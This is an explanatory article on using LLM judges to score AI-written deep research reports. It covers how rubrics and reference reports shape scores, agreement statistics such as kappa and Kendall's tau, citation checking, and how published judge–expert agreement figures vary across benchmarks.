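# LLM judges of report quality: how reliable they are, why their scores are kept advisory, and how to validate them

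## What an LLM judge is, and what makes its score advisory

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to assess a text and return a score, a label or a preference. The text can be a chat reply, a summary or a piece of code. Since 2025 it has often been a long research report, because language models now write those too. The writer model is the model or system that produced the report. The judge and writer may come from different developers or be the same model, in which case the judge may rate the report too highly (self-preference).

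Systems that write such reports are called deep research agents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they work. The agent receives a question, calls a web search tool and a page-fetching tool repeatedly until it has a pool of evidence, and then writes a report from the question and the evidence. According to the paper, a good report must simultaneously base its claims on the evidence, stay consistent across sources and answer the whole question. OpenAI added such an agent to ChatGPT in February 2025. It works for 5 to 30 minutes, draws on hundreds of online sources and cites them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). From April 2025, Pro subscribers could run 250 queries a month.

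Reading research reports takes longer than requesting them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts about $31 an hour to read and rank three reports on a scientific question. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. At that pace, a month's allowance of 250 reports would take more than 60 hours to read.

The problem is worse for benchmarks, which compare many systems on the same questions. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put 144 questions to 16 agents, producing 2,304 reports. At the pace above, one expert would need roughly 600 hours to read each report once, at a cost of just under $20,000. A well-funded project could pay that once, but hardly again for every new model. Those readings would also produce only an overall ranking, whereas the benchmark checks each report against about 300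 criteria. A model gave the resulting verdicts, some 700,000 in all. People reviewed 3,695 labels from 12 reports, and three experts rated 72 whole reports. *CompareDR* (2026) has similar proportions, with 23,256 machine judgments on pairs of reports and 80 pairs that a person judged.

Some projects spend their experts' hours on the criteria instead. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) mentions a public benchmark whose 9,430 criteria took more than 400 hours of expert review. In medicine, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 3,108 sets of criteria took 919 clinician hours. Each set cost about $29.50, compared with two cents for a model-written set.

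### What goes into a judge and what comes out

An LLM that judges reports normally receives the question, the report and a rubric, a written list of criteria that sometimes have weights. The rubric takes the place of an answer key, which open-ended questions don't have. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives the lack of an answer key as the reason benchmarks in the field combine LLM judges with rubrics.

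Some judges see more than the report they are scoring. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also shows the judge a second report on the same question for comparison, because early trials with one report at a time produced uniformly high scores. In a separate citation check, the judge receives a claim and the text of the web page cited for it, and returns "support" or "not support". A judge that sees only the report can tell whether a claim has a citation and whether it sounds plausible, but not whether the cited page supports it.

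In pointwise judging, the judge scores one report alone. It may return a number, such as 7 out of 10, or a label, such as "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied" in *DRBench Pro*. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two reports and returns a preference or a tie. Most judges can also give reasons, which help a reader find the passage at issue but are generated like the rest of the output and can be wrong in the same ways.

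Automatic scoring of text predates LLM judges. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. This works badly for open-ended questions, since two good answers may have few words in common. The modern method dates from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Six chatbots answered the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. People still cite this result as evidence that a model can stand in for a human rater. However, it concerned short chat answers from the models of 2023, and the same paper reported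 that judges tended to favour whichever answer came first and could be misled by padding.

### Five uses of a score, in order of power

Whether an LLM judge's score is advisory depends on how it is used. It is advisory when a person sees it, considers the report and decides, and no automatic step acts on the score. It is binding when an automatic step uses it to select, pass, block or rank reports, or to train a model. For example, a score of 6 out of 10 is binding if a script discards every report that scores below 7.

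| What someone does with the score | What a wrong score leads to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it to a reader who decides | The reader notices the error, or gives way to the score | Advisory |
| Chooses what a person checks first (triage) | A bad report with a high score goes to the back of the queue and may stay there | In between |
| Picks the best of several drafts | The better draft disappears before anyone reads it | Binding |
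| Sets a pass mark | A bad report goes out, or a good one does not | Binding |
| Rewards the writer model in training | The writer model produces more reports with the same fault | Binding |

Even the weakest of these uses can influence a reader's judgment. During the MT-Bench voting, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from their own. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those changes were presumably corrections, though we can't tell from the figures how many. The figures do show that a reader who has seen the score no longer judges independently of it.

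When a score is used for triage, it is only partly advisory. Suppose a team has time to read 20 reports out of 100 and picks the 20 with the lowest scores. The score is advisory for those 20, because a person reads each one and can overrule it, but final for the other 80, which nobody reads. A team can work this way for months while believing that people make all the decisions.

Scores on a leaderboard also count as binding, because they alone determine how the systems are ranked. Whether this does harm depends on how people use the ranking.

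Training is at the far end because its effects outlast the scored report. In reinforcement learning, the training process makes outputs that earned a high reward more probable in future. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 questions with about seven or eight criteria each, where an answer's score is the share of criteria it satisfies. That share is a number between 0 and 1, so a training process can use it directly as a reward. If the judge and writer are the same model, or have the same blind spots, the result is a self-grading loop, in which the judge's errors shape the next round of writing.

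### Measuring whether judge and humans agree

How much influence a score should have depends partly on how well it matches the judgment of competent people. The most common measure of this is percentage agreement, the share of items to which the judge and a human give the same label, but it can make a judge look much better than it is.

If human experts accept 90 of 100 reports and reject 10, a judge that passes every report, regardless of quality, agrees with the experts on 90% of them but lets through all ten bad ones.

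Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same acceptance rate but assigned labels at random. In the example, the experts accept 90% and the judge 100%, so $p_e$ is 0.90 × 1.00 for joint acceptances plus 0.10 × 0 for joint rejections, or 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

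A second judge catches eight of the ten bad reports but wrongly rejects eight good ones. It disagrees with the experts ten times, so percentage agreement is 90% for both judges. But the second judge accepts only 84 reports, which lowers chance agreement to 0.772 and gives a kappa of about 0.56.

Kappa treats accepting a bad report and rejecting a good one as equal errors, which they may not be for a medical or legal report. Anyone setting a pass mark would also want the number of bad reports the judge accepted. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) switched from Cohen's kappa to Scott's pi after an early version, citing documented theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi is a similar measure that calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels.

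A low kappa also needs careful interpretation. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, including models from early 2026, on the MT-Bench votes and found that a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. Their 85% excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, and 85% agreement on an even two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70. The lower figure makes sense if their kappa includes ties. The original 2023 results are consistent with this. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random choice among three options would give 33% agreement, so kappa would be about 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for the humans. A kappa near 0.5 on this test therefore reflects how often people disagree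 with each other at least as much as it reflects a poor judge.

Kappa in this form suits labels. For scores and orderings, researchers use rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on how far each item moves between the two lists. If experts rank four reports A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, B, D, C, five of the six pairs match, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, while rho is 0.8. A tau in one paper therefore can't be compared with a rho in another. Huang and colleagues report both for the same expert ratings, with a tau of 0.70 to 0.75 and a rho of 0.78 to 0.83.

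Rank correlation does not depend on how high the scores are overall. If a judge adds two points to every report's score, its rank correlation with the experts stays the same, but a report the experts would have given a 5 now meets a pass mark of 7.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on whether reports or systems are ranked. Report-level agreement compares the judge's and humans' scores for each report. System-level agreement compares their average scores across all of each system's reports. System-level agreement is usually much easier to achieve, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and errors that affect every system equally don't change the ranking.

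Thakur and colleagues had judges mark nine language models' answers to trivia questions, a task on which human markers almost never disagree. One baseline judge was a string-matching program that marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. Its agreement with humans on single answers was mediocre, with a Scott's pi of 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99, on a par with GPT-4 Turbo.

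*DeepResearch Bench* shows the same gap for reports. Du and colleagues had experts score the reports of four systems on 50 tasks. Their judge agreed with the experts on which of two reports was better about 71% of the time, while its average scores for the four systems lay almost on a straight line when plotted against the experts' averages. But four systems are very few for such a test, because they can be ranked in only 24 ways, and a judge that ranked them at random would match the experts' order once in 24 tries on average.

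A judge with good system-level agreement may therefore be suitable for deciding which of two report-writing products is better on average, but a poor choice for setting a pass mark, which applies to one report at a time. Picking the best of several drafts is probably even harder, because drafts of one report by one writer model will mostly be close in quality. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans was close to 100% when one chatbot was far better than the other, but fell to about 70% when the two were close.

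## How a report is turned into a score

How well a judge agrees with experts depends partly on its instructions. The same model can give a report one overall mark, answer 30 yes-or-no questions about it, or check its citations one by one. Different formulas then turn these results into a score.

### One overall mark

The simplest rubric describes what each mark from 1 to 5 means, and the judge's mark is the score. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tried this while developing *LiveResearchBench*, a benchmark of 100 research tasks from daily life, business and academia. In slides for a conference talk, they put the judge's alignment with humans at under 50%. In the paper, they give a figure of under 60% for single marks on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges.

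The judges' explanations gave general praise, for example that a report was well written overall, instead of identifying problems in particular sentences. According to Wang and colleagues, a judge that had settled on a good overall impression rarely examined the report in detail, so it missed errors and gave inflated marks. A single mark is also hard to act on, since a 3 could be due to weak research or poor presentation.

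They therefore split the mark into six measures and gave the judge a more concrete task for each:

- For presentation and coverage, the judge answers yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share that the report passes. The ten presentation questions are the same for every report. The coverage questions depend on the task. For a report on the US market for enterprise AI services, one of them asks whether it gives the market size for 2024 and 2025.
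- For consistency and for citation association (whether factual claims have citations at all), the judge lists every problem it can find. A table converts the number of problems into a score: none gives 100, one or two give 90, nine or ten give 50, and 18 or more give 10.
- For depth of analysis, the judge compares the report with a baseline report and gives each of them 0 to 5 points on five aspects, such as critical evaluation. A lead of more than one point out of 25 is a win. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the reports in the opposite order the second time.
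- For citation accuracy, a judge with web access opens the cited pages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both act as judges, and the final score is the average of the two.

Wang and colleagues report agreement with humans of 82% to 100% for these measures. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because they measured agreement differently. For presentation, an expert answered 300 questions alone, then read the models' answers and reasons and said which judge they preferred. The 98.3% agreement figure is the share of cases where the expert sided with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. For consistency, people agreed that 82% of 128 problems the judges reported were real. This figure doesn't account for problems the judges missed.

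The new tasks also have weaknesses. The coverage judge is given only the question, the checklist and the report, so an invented market size can pass as easily as a correct one. An acknowledgment that the figure couldn't be found fails, because the prompt rules out credit for missing information. Counting problems penalizes longer reports. Ten uncited claims lower the score of a 10,000-word report as much as that of a 1,000-word one, though they make up a much smaller share of the longer report.

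### Criteria and a reference report for each task

Du and colleagues use four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes weights for the dimensions several times, and the averages become the final weights. It also writes and weights criteria within each dimension. It then receives the task, the criteria, the report and a reference report on the same task, and marks both reports on every criterion.

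The weighted marks add up to a total for each report:

$$S = \sum_d W_d \sum_k w_{d,k}\, s_{d,k}$$

Here $W_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$, $w_{d,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ within it, and $s_{d,k}$ is the report's mark on that criterion. The final score is the report's share of the two totals:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A report with marks of 7, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10 has a weighted total of 7.0. If the reference report gets 8 on all four, the final score is 7/(7 + 8), or 46.7 on a scale of 100.

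A score of 50 therefore means that the report is as good as the reference, not that it is half right. The formula also compresses scores into a narrow range. If the reference has a total of 8, a perfect report gets only 55.6, and a report with a total of 4 still gets 33.3. The four deep research agents in the original test all scored between 40 and 49. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute values.

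They also tested which parts of the method mattered. The full method agreed with experts on 71% of report pairs, compared with 59% for a plain scoring prompt. Agreement fell to 67% without the reference and to 68% with one fixed set of criteria for all tasks. Removing all the weights made almost no difference, so the weighting seems to contribute much less than the reference does.

The reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which runs on the same model as the judge. The midpoint of the scale is therefore the quality of one commercial product in April 2025. Gemini Deep Research came first when it was scored, with 48.9, close to the 50 expected when a product is compared with its own reports. A weak reference report also makes the comparison less informative. If it leaves out an important objection, the comparison won't show that the report being scored lacks it too.

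When used as judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini each agreed with the experts on about 71% of pairs, almost exactly as often as Gemini did. The method's agreement with experts therefore doesn't depend on having Gemini as the judge. But the references presumably still came from Gemini, so we can learn little about their effect from this test.

### Expert checklists with penalties

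Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had people write every criterion. Each of their 101 tasks has between 20 and 43 criteria, with weights from −5 to 5. A positive weight rewards something that a good report contains, and a negative weight penalizes a fault. The judge receives the task, the report and a criterion, and labels the criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. These labels count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The score is

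$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is the value of its label. Only positive weights count in the denominator, so a report that has every merit and no faults scores 1.

One task asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. Three of its criteria are:

| Criterion | Weight | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | Satisfied | 5 |
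| Mentions policy or regulatory responses | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Makes blanket statements without citations | −4 | Not satisfied (fault absent) | 0 |

On these three criteria alone, the report scores 5/(5 + 3), or 0.625. The absence of the fault adds no points, but its presence would subtract 4 and lower the score to (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. A report with the fault and neither merit would score −4/8, or −0.5.

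If the judge finds the fault partially present, the penalty is 2 points and the score is 0.375. Sharma and colleagues also tested a version with two labels, in which "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied". This version is stricter about merits but more lenient about faults. In this example, the partially present fault carries no penalty, so the score returns to 0.625.

The judges matched the experts' labels much better with two labels than with three. Sharma and colleagues measured this with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the judge's accuracy over the labels, with equal weight for each label. It was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity, but some of the difference arises because merging two labels removes every disagreement between them.

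Interchangeable points are a bigger problem for anyone setting a pass mark. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory in principle, but a report can miss a 5-point requirement and make up the loss by meeting two optional criteria worth 3 and 2. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish. To tell which, a user would have to check the mandatory criteria separately.

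The best system, Gemini Deep Research, satisfied 67.7% of the weighted criteria when partial credit was counted. Sharma and colleagues compare this with the scores below 50 on *DeepResearch Bench* and take both results as signs of fundamental limitations. The comparison seems mistaken, because a score just below 50 on that benchmark only means that a report is nearly as good as the reference.

Expert criteria also depend on who counts as an expert. Sharma and colleagues' experts had strong science or engineering backgrounds and skill in designing tasks. They worked on familiar subjects but were not necessarily specialists. Such people can probably spot a missing section more reliably than a subtle error in a specialist argument.

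*DRACO* (2026) is another benchmark with expert criteria and an LLM judge. According to Steel.dev's leaderboard page, *DRACO* (2026), the benchmark's 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's deep research product, and its criteria cover accuracy, completeness, presentation and citation. None of the other benchmarks in its comparison takes tasks directly from a widely available product of this kind. Using real requests makes the tasks realistic but ties them to what one company's customers ask. Perplexity made the benchmark and also has a product in this market.

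Instead of writing criteria from scratch, experts can also review criteria that a model extracts from expert-written articles. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), the source of the 9,430 criteria mentioned earlier, does this with investigative articles. Each task has about 71 yes-or-no criteria covering information recall, analysis and presentation, and even the strongest systems satisfied fewer than half. Drawing criteria from expert articles avoids using a model's report as the standard, but a report may lose points for omitting something that one author happened to include, or gain nothing for a good point that the author missed.

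### Fixed criteria with expert guidance

Criteria that change with each task make it hard to compare results across tasks. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 101 items to every report. It defines seven dimensions of quality, based on 80 existing standards for research and professional writing, and divides them into 25 subdimensions and then into the items. Experts created its 50 tasks by turning questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult exam questions, into requests for reports.

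Fixed items can't include the particular facts or arguments that a good report on quantum physics or medieval history needs. So for each task, an expert also writes guidance, which is a list of concrete statements about what an adequate report should cover. A second expert from the same field reviews the guidance.

The judge receives the task, the report, the guidance and the items. It gives each item a mark from 1 to 10 with a short reason, and the marks are combined into scores for five dimensions: request fulfilment, analytical soundness, structure, format and style, and ethics. A separate program checks the report's claims against its sources to score the other two dimensions, information integrity and information sufficiency. Evaluating one report costs roughly $0.50 to $1.

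To test the method, Han and colleagues collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. They ran five judge models on the reports, starting with a plain prompt for an overall assessment and adding one part at a time. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters.

| Judge's instructions | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports |
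|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.46 | 68% |
| With dimensions | 0.32 | 77% |
| With dimensions and 101 items | 0.33 | 76% |
| With dimensions, items and expert guidance | 0.55 | 84% |

Adding dimensions brought the judges closer to the experts but made them agree less with one another. Both can happen because alpha falls when one judge is stricter than another, even if they rank the reports in the same order. This result also shows why agreement among judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people.

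The 101 items alone did not clearly help. Both kinds of agreement improved markedly only once the judges had the expert guidance, which suggests that they lacked subject knowledge more than detailed instructions. However, the sample is small, and because the guidance was added last, these figures don't show how well it would work with a plain prompt.

Even with guidance, a single judge was much less consistent than the panel of five. The intraclass correlation, a related measure of reliability, was 0.56 for a single judge and 0.87 for the panel's average.

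The guidance also makes the method hard to use outside a benchmark. Someone who asks a deep research agent a new question has no expert guidance for it, and getting some would require an expert who already knows much of the answer.

A second weakness is that the overall score is a plain average of the seven dimensions, so ethics and format count as much as analytical soundness. GPT-5.2 without web search scored 2.11 out of 10 for information integrity, but high marks for format and ethics lifted its average to 5.89. Claude Opus 4.5 in deep research mode scored 5.96 for integrity and had almost the same average, 5.98.

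### Checking claims against their sources

A report can satisfy most of these criteria and still cite pages that don't support its claims. Citation precision measures what share of the report's citations support the claims attached to them. Citation recall measures what share of the claims that need a source have a supporting citation.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims that need a source and gives one citation each for 20 of them. If 18 of those citations support their claims, precision is 18/20, or 90%, but recall is 18/40, or 45%. A writer model could raise its precision by citing only its safest claims.

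Du and colleagues measure citation accuracy, a form of precision, by comparing claims with the cited pages. A model first extracts each cited statement with its web address and merges duplicates. The score for a task is the number of supported statements divided by the number checked, or zero if the report has no citations. In a test on 100 statements, the model agreed with people on 96% of the statements they judged supported and 92% of those they judged unsupported.

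High citation accuracy is weak evidence that the rest of a report is good. Of the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, at 94%, but the lowest score for report quality. It averaged about ten supported statements per task, while Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 with an accuracy of 81%. For this reason, Du and colleagues report the number of supported statements alongside the accuracy.

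The citation association measure in *LiveResearchBench* is closer to recall, since its judge looks for claims without a citation. But this judge doesn't see the cited pages, so it misses plausible citations that don't support their claims. For example, Open Deep Research, an open-source agent that Wang and colleagues ran on GPT-5, had the second-highest citation association score among 17 systems, but a judge that opened the cited pages found an average of 92 citation errors in each of the agent's market analysis reports. In about 68 of these, the page was available and relevant but didn't support the claim. The others were invalid or irrelevant links.

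Wang and colleagues group the claims that cite the same page so that the judge doesn't have to reopen it for each claim. The judge first checks whether the link works, then whether the start of the page is relevant. Only if it is does the judge read on to check whether the page supports the claims.

Many claims have no citation of their own because they rely on one given earlier. Han and colleagues therefore have a model trace each claim back to the sentences it depends on and apply their citations to it. In their example, one sentence cites a source for the efficiency of a new type of solar cell, and the next attributes the improvement to the cell's layers without a citation. The checker looks for support for both claims in that source. A later claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane has no earlier citation to rely on, so the checker can't verify it.

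Each step introduces errors. In the configuration Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use, the model found about 91% of the claims that human annotators had marked, so some claims were never checked. The judge also verified claims less accurately when it saw less of the source. Its F1 score was 91.6 with full pages and 87.3 with only the passages that a search had selected as relevant. Han and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy because using only those passages cut the cost by almost three quarters.

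Even a perfect check would show only that the source supports the claim. If the source is wrong, a report that repeats its mistake still gets full marks for citation accuracy.

### Who writes the criteria

The designs also differ in how much of the standard comes from a model.

| Benchmark | Who writes the criteria | What the judge compares the report with | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, within four dimensions chosen by people | A report by Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
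| *LiveResearchBench* | For coverage, GPT-5, with expert corrections | For depth, a report by an agent running on GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Experts | Nothing beyond the criteria | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *DEER* | Experts | Expert guidance for the task | GPT-5.2 |

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Gemini influences the same score through the criteria, the reference and the verdict. Suppose a task concerns a drug for older patients, and Gemini fails to account for the need to adjust the dose for poor kidney function. The criteria will then probably omit this, the reference may too, and the judge is unlikely to detect its absence from a report. A report that does mention it may get no credit. Running the judge again won't reveal the problem, because the criteria and the reference still have the same gap. Sharma and colleagues criticize this kind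 of design as circular.

GPT-5 has three roles in *LiveResearchBench* too. It drafts the checklists, which experts then correct, writes the baseline reports, and shares the judging with a second model. The checklists and baseline reports affect separate measures, coverage and depth respectively. Still, the three highest average scores went to GPT-5 and two agents running on it. This may reflect GPT-5's quality, but the results don't rule out a bias in its favour.

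Model-written criteria are not always worse. Du and colleagues found that criteria Gemini wrote for each task matched expert preferences better than a fixed set did. But Sharma and colleagues found a large loss when a model expanded and rephrased expert-written criteria. With two labels, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by one to three points. The experts' labels presumably referred to the original wording, so the fall probably means that the model changed the meaning of some criteria when it was only supposed to clarify them.

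Experts spend less time reviewing a model's draft criteria than writing their own, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the draft can anchor the experts' judgment. Sharma and colleagues' project took more than 2,800 hours for 2,593 criteria and the accompanying tasks, or a little over an hour per criterion. The expert review for *DeepResearch Bench II* took about two and a half minutes per criterion. That may be long enough to correct or delete a bad criterion, but it leaves little time to work out which criteria are missing.

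## How closely judges agree with expert readers

Experts often disagree about which of two research reports is better, so a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agree with each other, a rate known as the human ceiling. Hwang and colleagues measured both rates for ScholarQA-CS2, the Allen Institute's benchmark for reports on computer science. The judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs of reports, close to the 55.0% on which the experts agreed with each other.

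### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

The benchmark has 200 questions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges each report on four measures, and the score is their average. The first two are citation precision and citation recall. The third, answer recall, is the share of necessary points that the report covers, based on a list that a model writes for each question. The fourth, answer relevance, is the share of paragraphs that address the question. The benchmark includes it because, in an early analysis, deep research systems strayed off topic more often than they invented facts.

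Five experts took part, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of the 200 questions, two experts read the same reports from three of six systems, and each awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. They followed their own preferences, not the benchmark's four measures. Each question gave three pairs of reports to compare, for a total of 600. The judge's numerical scores are rarely identical, so Hwang and colleagues counted small differences as ties, setting the threshold so that the judge had about as many ties as the experts.

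Two raters choosing at random among three outcomes would agree between a third and half of the time, unless ties were very common, so 51.6% and 55.0% are both modest. The judge's agreement rose to 62.4% on pairs where the two experts agreed with each other, but the judge still differed from them on more than a third of these clearer cases.

Kendall's tau between the judge and the experts was 0.25 for individual reports. If there were no ties, the judge would have put five of every eight pairs of reports in the same order as the experts. Tau was 0.40 for the six systems' average scores, which is surprisingly low given that averaging should partly cancel out errors on individual reports.

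Much of the disagreement came from Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the judge ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. Moving one system by three places reverses three of the 15 pairs of systems, which is enough to lower tau from 1 to 0.6. Without Elicit, tau rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to the same format and suspect this made Elicit's less appealing to people. Even if they are right, the results without Elicit probably overstate how well the judge would rank a new system, because nobody would know in advance which system to leave out.

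Changing the judge model had little effect. Hwang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash again and tried five other configurations: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. Agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%, and tau for the systems from 0.40 to 0.53. The judges' scores correlated strongly with each other, at 0.73 to 0.92. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may agree with the experts more often. But they would still be scoring the same four measures, which may not be what the experts cared about.

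The experts also valued different things, so a judge that returns a single score can't match all of them. In a smaller part of the study, they rated the reports on each measure before stating an overall preference. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

These ratings also show that a judge can measure coverage reasonably well even if it predicts overall preferences badly. Among experts who had chosen questions close to their own field, the judge's answer recall score matched their overall preference on only 25.0% of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3%.

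### Why published figures differ so much

Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement figures from other benchmarks, including *DeepResearch Bench*, ResearchQA, OpenScholar (scientific questions) and DeepResearchGym (real user queries on general topics).

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
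| *DeepResearch Bench* | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |

ResearchQA's judge has the highest percentage agreement with experts, but it is nine points below the experts' agreement with each other. The judge in ScholarQA-CS2 is only about three points below. Agreement among experts varies across the studies as much as the judges' agreement does, so the way the studies were set up must explain much of the variation.

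One cause is the treatment of ties. ScholarQA-CS2 counts two experts as disagreeing if one calls a tie and the other prefers a report. Hwang and colleagues state that half credit for such cases would raise the experts' agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be correct as described, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Perhaps they gave full credit, in which case the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs. Either way, many of the disagreements were probably between "slightly better" and "about the same". Excluding ties removes these cases, which is partly why GPT-4's agreement with humans on MT-Bench was so much higher without ties.

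The gap in quality between the systems matters even more. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for different selections of their six systems:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

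The same judge and experts can therefore produce an agreement figure of 43% or 84%, depending on which systems are included. The figures for two systems are rough, since each is probably based on only about 40 pairs of reports, but the pattern is clear enough to show that a benchmark could raise its agreement figure just by adding a weak system.

In the first two rows, the judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other. A judge can do this without having better judgment than the experts if it consistently picks the report most of them prefer. Suppose that 80% of experts would prefer the stronger report in each pair. Two experts chosen at random would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a judge that always picked the stronger report would agree with an expert 80% of the time.

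Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In the smaller part of the study, four experts judged 60 pairs of reports on questions near their own field, and the judge agreed with them on 65.0%. Then all five experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately and judged 75 pairs of reports on them, and the judge agreed with them on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet match a specialist.

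That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference is less than eight points, and its standard error is about eight points even if we treat every pair as independent. The questions differed between the two groups, and the mathematician took part only in the second. A different system also replaced Elicit in the second group, which supports the conclusion. Elicit had caused so much disagreement that removing it should have raised agreement, but agreement was lower.

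Both groups agreed with the judge more often than the experts in the main study did. This may be because they rated the reports on the judge's four measures just before stating their preferences.

Finally, agreement percentages can count different things. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact match of 61.11% between the judge's and experts' rankings of three reports for each of 120 queries. The researchers probably counted each report's position or each pair of reports, because 220 out of 360 gives 61.11% and no whole number of rankings out of 120 does. A random order would get a third of the positions or half of the pairs right, but only one in six complete rankings, so 61.11% is less impressive than it would be for complete rankings. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's prompts on reports for the same 120 queries until its scores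 were close to the experts', so new queries would probably give a lower figure.

### Better results on whole reports

Some studies of whole reports found higher agreement than the ScholarQA-CS2 study did. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of generating research ideas. An automated pipeline refined 40 ideas, ran small experiments on them and wrote reports on the results. GPT-5.5 then judged which reports were better. To check its judgments, Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

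The judge agreed with 68% of these judgments, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that it matches the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

With only ten pairs, however, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The result also fits the earlier explanation, because if 70% of experts preferred the same report in every pair, two of them would agree 58% of the time, and a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with 70% of them. Siding with the majority may be good enough for comparing methods of generating ideas, which is how Artiles and colleagues used the judge, but the majority could be wrong. If most of the experts overlooked a flaw in an experiment, a judge that also overlooked it would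 have had a higher agreement rate than one that caught it.

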